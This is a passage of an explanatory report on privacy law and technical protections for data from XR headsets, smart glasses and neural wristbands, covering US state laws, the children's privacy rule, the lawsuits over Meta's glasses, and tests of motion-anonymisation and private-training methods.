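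| State and start date | What counts as neural data | Does it cover the wristband? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral measurements, protected if used or intended for identification | Only if somebody uses the signal to identify the wearer |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral measurements, but nothing inferred from non-neural data | Probably |
| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral measurements, but not physical effects such as movement | Probably not |
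| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central measurements only | No |

Meta could argue that the band measures muscles and not nerves. That would be a little awkward, because muscle fibres discharge in response to signals from motor nerves, and Meta's own researchers have called the technology a neuromotor interface.

Even California law gives the wearer little protection. She can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive data, but this right doesn't apply if the company isn't collecting the data to infer things about her. Interpreting a pinch as "play music" doesn't infer anything about her character or health, but checking her tremor for signs of Parkinson's disease does. The right probably doesn't cover training a better gesture model on the signals she sends with a fault report.

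These laws also give gaze data little protection. Montana lists pupil dilation among the physical effects it excludes, and in California a conclusion about someone's mood drawn from their eye movements would be an inference from non-neural data, which the state's definition of neural data also excludes.

### Children under 13

Federal law protects children's data more broadly than any of these states protects data about adults' movements. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires online services that are aimed at children, or that know they have a child user, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published an amended version on 22 April 2025. It took effect that June, and the FTC gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

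The amended rule covers biometric identifiers that can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual, such as faceprints, voiceprints and gait patterns. A child playing Beat Saber hardly takes a step, so the child's movements may not count as a gait pattern. But the list of examples is open, unlike the list in Illinois, so other data is covered if it can be used to recognise somebody. The Beat Saber study is good evidence that head and hand movements can be used this way, at least within one game. A company could answer that recognition largely fails across games, and no court has settled the question.

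When it issued the rule, the FTC said that giving a child's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service and therefore requires separate parental consent. A headset app could not bundle that consent with permission to play. A company that trains its own model on the data needs only the parent's ordinary consent, but it must describe how it uses the data and may not keep it indefinitely.

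The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers information collected from a child who is using a service, such as a ten-year-old wearing a headset. It does not protect a child who walks past a stranger's smart glasses.

### The class action over Meta's glasses

The largest American case over smart glasses is mainly about advertising and consent. On 4 March 2026, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America in federal court in California, days after the first reports of what reviewers in Nairobi had seen. According to *Smart Glasses and Privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the plaintiffs object to slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". They argue that Meta did not make it clear enough that footage could go to its servers and human reviewers.

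Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that consumers pay more for products they expect to be private. Buyers can therefore claim a financial loss even if no reviewer saw their footage, because they paid for privacy they didn't get. This argument doesn't help bystanders, who didn't buy the product.

The amended complaint that added bystanders to the case was filed on 31 August, according to Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026). It argues that even a bystander who sees the glasses and agrees to the recording "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". This is the strongest point in the bystanders' case because it would hold even if the recording light worked perfectly. The complaint also alleges that Meta's face blurring doesn't work and that workers who raised concerns lost their jobs (MLex, *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses,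 amended claims filed*, 2026).

A separate *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 March, relies on the federal Wiretap Act and California's privacy and consumer laws. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting conversations but generally allows it if one party consents. Meta has an obvious defence when a wearer asks the assistant a question, because the wearer is speaking to Meta's service. The Act fits accidental recordings better. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that another user sued in October, alleging that his glasses had recorded several conversations although he had not said the wake phrase.

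Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them, and repeated its earlier defence of human review. That defence is a partial answer to the wearers, who chose to use the assistant, but bystanders made no such choice.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The case is now a consolidated suit, and as of the autumn a class of bystanders had been proposed but not certified (Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*). Before bystanders can sue as a class, a judge must find that their claims have enough in common, and they may struggle to show who was in which picture.

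Unlike wearers, most bystanders have not accepted Meta's terms for the glasses, which may give them an advantage in court. In a case about Facebook users' voiceprints, a federal judge said that Meta's privacy and use terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*.

### The senators' questions and the gap in federal law

In March 2026, Senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley wrote to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about face recognition. They asked how Meta would get express consent from every person whose biometric data its glasses capture, and how long it would keep that data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A wearer may pass hundreds or thousands of people in a day, according to *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology* (Office of Senator Merkley).

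In October, Wyden and Markey turned to AI training. They accept that a human reviewer may sometimes need to see a picture to provide a service that the person in it knowingly requested. They object to showing intimate pictures to strangers for training, and argue that keeping the pictures for that purpose also gives people more time to leak or misuse them. According to Cole, they asked which imagery Meta trains on and whether it had assessed how the glasses might help voyeurs. Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, reports that Meta had until 25 November to reply. The letter could not compel an answer.

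No federal statute generally requires a company to get an adult's consent before it makes a faceprint, records gaze or head movement, or trains a model on any of them. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a company that made false privacy claims, but it would have a harder case against one that openly described the same practices. Federal health privacy law covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, but not a headset maker that infers an illness from a user's data.

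Two bills introduced in 2025 would address some of these problems. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that use their personal data to train AI without their express prior consent. It would help a man photographed at a café table more than any state biometric law, provided he found out about the picture. The MIND Act would mainly have the FTC study neural data, so it would not by itself give wristband wearers new rights. Either bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

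The Illinois list gives some support to critics of device-specific rules, such as ITIF, who prefer one general federal privacy law. Legislators listed the identifiers that worried people in 2008, so the law doesn't cover the movement data that headsets constantly collect. Similarly, a law written for smart glasses in 2026 could soon fail to cover earbuds with cameras. The children's rule is a better model because it covers data that can be used to recognise someone, whatever device collected it.

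The general privacy law that critics prefer doesn't exist, and Americans outside a few states would have little protection while they waited for it. Some problems also come from the device itself. A general privacy law could give someone the right to have their picture deleted, but they would still need a visible recording light or some other signal to know the picture existed.

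## Technical protections and how they fared in tests

In most American states, a woman who plays Beat Saber online has little legal control over her movement data. Software can protect her in a different way, by altering the data before other people get it. Whom it protects her from depends on where it acts. Ibragimov and colleagues sorted 50 papers on defences for motion data this way, though they did not treat training as a separate category:

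| Where the protection acts | Whom it guards against | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sensor records | Everyone, including the device maker | 3 |
| On the live stream | Apps, game servers or other users, depending on where the software runs | 27 |
| On stored recordings | People who get only the altered copy | 20 |
| During training | People who query or download the finished model | Not counted |

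Only a protection that acts before the sensor works against the device maker.

### Before the sensor

A wearer can cover the eye cameras, change her gait with different shoes, deliberately move in an unusual way, or sit down. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) cites an experiment in which seating everyone, which evened out their heights, made them harder to identify.

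These methods don't require trusting any company, but they are inconvenient. Users who cover the eye cameras can't select buttons by looking at them, and few people will walk unnaturally for an hour to disguise their gait. Sitting hides only height, and in the Beat Saber study most of the models' accuracy came from how people moved.

Another likely reason there are so few papers is that researchers have to recruit people to test a pair of shoes, while they can test a software filter on recordings they already have.

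### Differential privacy, worked through with a height

A multiplayer game has to know roughly where a player's head is, so software can't simply withhold the stream. It can add random noise, and differential privacy is a way to calculate how much. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for any set S of possible results,

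Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

On a headset, the dataset can be a single number, such as the player's height, and the headset adds the noise before sending anything. D and D′ are then any two heights the player might have. The formula limits how much more likely the headset is to send a particular noisy height if the player's true height is D rather than D′. A smaller ε means a stricter limit and more noise.

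Suppose heights lie between 150 and 190 cm and ε is 4. Two players can differ by at most 40 cm, so the usual method adds noise to each height from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with a scale of 40 ÷ 4 = 10 cm. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14 cm, and the noise is smaller than 10 cm about 63% of the time. A woman who is 165 cm tall might appear as 172 cm in one session and 151 cm in the next.

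For two players 10 cm apart in height, any published height is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to come from one as from the other, so it is little help in telling them apart. For players of 150 and 190 cm, the ratio can reach e⁴ ≈ 55, so the published height will often reveal which player it came from. Setting ε to 1 would cut that maximum to 2.7, but the standard deviation of the published height would be about 57 cm, and a player's avatar could be as short as a toddler.

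The protection also weakens with repetition, because the ε values add up. If the software draws new noise in each of 100 sessions, somebody who knows that all 100 belong to the same woman can cancel most of the noise by averaging the published heights. The average will typically be within a centimetre or two of her real height.

### MetaGuard, an incognito mode for VR

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) describes an early application of this idea to VR, a game add-on called MetaGuard, and compares it to a browser's private mode. At the start of each session, MetaGuard randomly picks a false height, arm span, room size and distance between the eyes, and keeps them until the session ends. If a value falls outside a realistic range, which for height is about 150 to 183 cm, it picks again.

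MetaGuard scales movements instead of shifting them by a fixed amount. To make a 165 cm player appear 176 cm tall, it multiplies her head height by 176/165. When she crouches to half her height, her head appears at 88 cm, and when she lies on the floor, her head still touches it. If MetaGuard added 11 cm instead, her head would appear 11 cm above the floor when she lay down, and anyone watching could subtract the difference. MetaGuard scales arm span the same way, so hands that touch in reality also touch in the game.

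To hide whether a player is left-handed, MetaGuard uses a weighted random choice to determine whether to mirror both her avatar and her view of the virtual world. Mirroring makes all text in the game appear backwards.

Nair and colleagues replayed movement recordings from earlier studies of 56,082 people through MetaGuard and repeated the original attacks. Its three settings had these effects on attempts to measure 30 of those people:

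| What the attacker got right | No protection | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, within 5 cm | 70% | 53% | 45% | 33% |
| Arm span, within 7 cm | 87% | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Distance between the eyes, within 0.5 mm | 87% | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| Room size, within 2 m² | 78% | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Left- or right-handed | 97% | 92.5% | 75% | 57.5% |

MetaGuard reduced attackers' ability to identify people by as much as 96.0%.

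The effect on players is less certain, because the paper includes no user study. The researchers, who included a novice and an expert, chose the noise levels by playing three popular VR applications themselves. The medium setting changed arm span by 4.5 cm on average. The researchers argue that players will adapt, because people in other experiments learned to control virtual bodies unlike their own. For a game as precise as Beat Saber, they suggest that players might turn off the arm-span protection, which would leave arm span exposed.

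As a game add-on, MetaGuard protects users from the game's server and other players. If the headset's system software provided the same protection, it would also protect them from apps, but neither version protects them from the headset's maker.

MetaGuard also assumes that nobody can link one session to the next, for example by account name. A player who signs in under the same name every evening can keep one false height permanently. Others can then follow her from session to session, but they can't learn her real height by averaging her heights across sessions.

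### Masking the way someone moves

MetaGuard leaves the direction in which the head and hands point almost unchanged. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later showed that this data can identify players. The researchers trained a new neural network on more than three hours of play from each of 500 Beat Saber players. Given 30 seconds of just one of the four numbers that describe the left hand's rotation, the network identified the right player 84.2% of the time.

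The team then compared two attackers on 1,000 more typical players. One attacker trains on ordinary recordings and doesn't know that the target uses a protection. The other knows, trains on protected recordings, and so learns to ignore whatever the protection scrambles. The table gives the share of players each one identified, using either the method from the original Beat Saber study or the new network:

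| Protection | Beat Saber study's method, unaware | Same method, aware | New network, unaware | New network, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| MetaGuard | 67.0% | 84.3% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard barely hindered the aware attacker with the new network. MetaGuard's mathematical guarantee still holds, but it covers only the measurements that MetaGuard adds noise to, and the network used the other measurements.

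Deep motion masking, the team's replacement, works like a voice changer for movement. The researchers first trained one network to detect whether two recordings show the same level of the game, regardless of the player, and another to detect whether they show the same player, regardless of the level. They then trained a masking network to alter a recording so that the first network still matches it to the original's level but the second classifies it as a different player. Thirty-two random numbers, drawn at the start of each session, determine the new identity. A final network removes some of the jitter. The process takes less than a millisecond per reading, so it can run during play.

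Masking looks far stronger than MetaGuard, but the result calls for caution. With the new network, the aware attacker did much worse than the unaware one, 0.1% against 3.7%, and an attacker with both would use the better one. Nair and colleagues think the masking network was especially good at fooling this design because they had trained it against a similar one.

The aware attackers also trained on only one masked session per player. The researchers have published the code, and many players' original recordings are on a public leaderboard under their profiles. An attacker could mask those recordings hundreds of times with different random numbers and train on all the results. The paper does not test this attack, and masking has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

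To test whether the masking was visible, the researchers showed 182 people, most of them expert Beat Saber players, sets of four replays and asked which one, if any, had been altered. When none had been altered, people still picked one 18% of the time. They spotted masked replays only slightly more often than that, but spotted replays altered by MetaGuard nearly three times as often as masked ones. The participants only watched replays and did not play with the masking applied.

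A classifier could tell masked recordings from natural ones almost 100% of the time, although it could not tell whose the masked ones were. If only a few players used masking, an observer could still tell that a masked recording came from one of them.

In a simulation of 1,000 Beat Saber games, masking moved the cuts by an average of 6.5 cm relative to the centre of the block and changed scores by an average of 0.7%. These changes would be acceptable in a casual game but not in remote surgery. For such uses, the researchers suggest sending other people a masked stream and handling the precise data separately in secure hardware. They trained the masking system only on Beat Saber because no other VR application has nearly as much data.

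### Protecting the eyes but not the head

Most protections cover one kind of data, and an attacker may have several. Aziz and Komogortsev tested the consequences with recordings of 38 people who explored virtual scenes in two sessions. They blurred gaze by replacing each reading with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds. For the head and hands they used the parts of MetaGuard that disguise height and arm span. A recognition model then tried to match people across the two sessions:

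| Data the attacker has | Nothing protected | Only gaze protected | Everything protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 62.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gaze and head | 62.5% | 70% | 32.8% |
| Gaze, head and hands | 75% | 72.5% | 40.8% |

Blurring worked very well when the attacker had only gaze data. It made no difference when the attacker also had head movement data, because the model could rely on that instead.

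In the cells with unprotected head data, results varied by 10 to 29 percentage points between test groups, so the rise from 62.5% to 70% is not meaningful. The fall to 10% and the return to 70% are too large to dismiss as variation between groups.

The paper gives the chance level as 2.6%, or one in 38. But the researchers tested each model only on the quarter of participants held out of its training, so the model was probably choosing among nine or ten people. Guessing would then be right about 10% of the time, and the blurred gaze data may not have helped the model identify people.

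The protection for the hands failed, as the model identified people more often from protected hand movements (54.4% of the time) than from unprotected ones (42.5%). Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that disguising arm span leaves habits of movement intact. This fits the finding that a network could recognise players from the rotation of one hand.

Apple withholds gaze data from apps. This keeps them from learning what a wearer looks at, but it doesn't stop an app that receives head movement data from recognising her.

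### Meta-Guardian and the problem of testing a filter

*Meta-Guardian* (Sood, Selvaraj and Qu, 2025), which is unrelated to MetaGuard, presents a filter for facial expressions and gaze that developers can add to their apps on Meta's Quest Pro. A small classifier uses 14 measurements, such as how far the jaw has dropped or the left eye has turned, to infer whether the wearer is, for example, relaxed or stressed. The filter can then remove sensitive signals before the app stores or sends them, or ask the wearer for permission.

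The filter is meant to guard against apps and eavesdroppers, and it relies on the headset and its operating system being trustworthy. It suits an honest developer who is worried about an advertising plug-in inside the app, but it does not protect against a dishonest developer, who can leave the filter out.

The researchers trained the classifier on 930 samples from people playing a game, watching emotional videos and sitting in a calm virtual scene, but don't report how many people took part. They compared the wearers' expressions with the filter on and off and found the patterns "remarkably consistent", which they present as proof that apps will keep working.

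That result is worrying for a privacy filter, because an app that gets nearly the same signal with the filter on can probably draw nearly the same conclusions about the wearer. Sood and colleagues did not test whether somebody given the filtered data could still identify people or read their moods. Their paper shows that a headset can run such a filter in real time, but it does not show that the filter protects wearers' privacy.

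### Stored recordings

Live protection has to work within milliseconds to avoid making the wearer sick, but software that alters recordings after the event has more time and can examine a whole session at once. Altering recordings afterward also suits game leaderboards, which need the original recording to detect cheating. In the arrangement Ibragimov and Ragan describe, a player uploads her real movements, the leaderboard checks her score, and the public sees only an altered copy.

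The player has to trust the leaderboard because it still receives the original movement data. Anyone who steals that data from the server gets it unaltered. Altered copies also can't protect the more than 100,000 people whose original movements are already in a research collection.

The simplest alterations are adding jitter, smoothing and dropping frames, and each spoils a replay in a different way. Smoothing, for example, makes a fast player look slow, which the player may dislike on a page meant to show their speed.

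### How researchers test their defences

Ibragimov and colleagues found that 42 of the 50 defence papers try to stop an attacker from recognising people. Far fewer address inferences about behaviour and preferences (eight papers), health (six), demographics (six) or states of mind (one). Nair and colleagues argue that hiding identity also protects people from these inferences, because nobody can link them to a name. Their argument holds for a fraudster who wants to write to a particular woman. But hiding her identity doesn't help much against a virtual shop that infers she is pregnant while she browses, since the shop can act on the guess without knowing who she is.

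Of the 50 papers, 26 test only against an attacker who doesn't know about the protection, 11 only against one who does, and five against both. So only 16 test against the more dangerous attacker, who knows about the protection. In tests of MetaGuard with the new network, knowing about the defence raised the attacker's success from 81.3% to 96.3%. An unaware attacker is also not very realistic for a popular product, because its protections would be advertised.

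These tests used small groups, with a median of 61 people, which can make a defence look worse or better than it is. It can look worse because a small group is easier to search than a large crowd. It can also look better because a small dataset gives the attacker little to learn from. Attacks on Beat Saber players, for example, improved greatly once the attackers had hours of data per person.

Protections that act before the sensor or on the live stream change what the wearer experiences, yet only ten of the 30 papers on them include a user study. Most researchers measure how far the altered movement strays from the original and treat a smaller distance as better. Ibragimov and Ragan tested that assumption by asking 286 people to rate Beat Saber replays that strayed from the original by an average of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11 cm. Distance explained 0.8% of the variation in each person's willingness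 to accept the protection, while their ratings of precision, timing, privacy risk and trust explained 37.5%.

The second figure somewhat overstates the value of user studies, because people who have just said they trust a system are likely to say, a few questions later, that they would use it. The participants were also mostly young computer science students, rating replays of another person's game. But 0.8% is low enough to show that distance alone is a poor guide, and the researchers sensibly recommend using both measures.

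The survey also asks for tests against both kinds of attacker and for published code. Only 18 of the 50 papers provide code, and without it other researchers can't easily retest a protection against a better attack, as happened with MetaGuard.

### Protections during training

While the methods above alter the data, others change how a company trains a model, to guard against people extracting memorised examples from it. These training methods do not protect the training set itself from theft, and most leave the company with the original recordings.

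Differentially private training applies the same definition to a model's parameters. At each step, the training software limits how far any single example can move the parameters, then adds random noise to the update. Training without that example would be nearly as likely to produce the same model, which makes membership inference difficult.

Adding noise during training makes the model worse and requires more computing. Performance drops most on unusual examples, because the noise hides patterns that appear only a few times. The researchers who extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion also tried this method on a small image generator, and training failed. Language models have fared better. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start. Google found no detectable memorisation in the standard test with 50-token passages, but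 rated the model about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The protection that differential privacy gives people in XR datasets depends heavily on what counts as one example. If the guarantee covers a single recording with an ε of 2, and a woman contributes 500 recordings, the guarantee for her weakens to an ε of 1,000, which is no meaningful guarantee. A developer would instead have to limit each person's total contribution, which takes either much more noise or many more people. Small XR datasets probably leak the most, and they are also the hardest to protect this way.

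Federated learning keeps recordings on users' devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the company combines. Google has used the method for word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Federated learning leaves no central store of raw recordings for hackers to steal, but the changes themselves can reveal information about users, as the research on wearable activity sensors showed. Developers can add differential privacy to reduce this risk, with the drawback already described.

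Federated learning is also poorly suited to smart glasses. A keyboard's predictive model learns from the next word the user types, so nobody has to label the data. But Meta's reviewers label pictures and correct the assistant's answers, which they can't do if the pictures never leave the wearer's phone.

Deleting someone's data from a trained model is the hardest of these tasks. Retraining the model without the data is certain to work, but for a large model it takes far too much computation to do for every request. A developer can reduce the computation by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Each deletion then requires retraining only one of those models. The combined model is usually less capable than a single model trained on all the data.

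Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model until it stops reproducing the unwanted example. These are less reliable, because a model can retain information it no longer outputs, and further training on related material sometimes makes it output that information again.

Researchers have rarely tested these protections on XR data. Ibragimov and colleagues list two 2025 papers by Kundu and others, *SecretVR* and *PrivateXR*, that apply differential privacy to XR data, each using data from 94 people. *SecretVR* is aimed specifically at membership inference. There seems to be no published test of private training, federated learning or deletion on a generative model trained on headset users' movements or gaze.

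A wearer who asks a company to remove her recordings from a model would also find it hard to check whether the company had done so. Membership tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on particular data, do only a little better than guessing on large models trained on each recording only once, so a negative result would be almost no evidence that her recordings had been removed.
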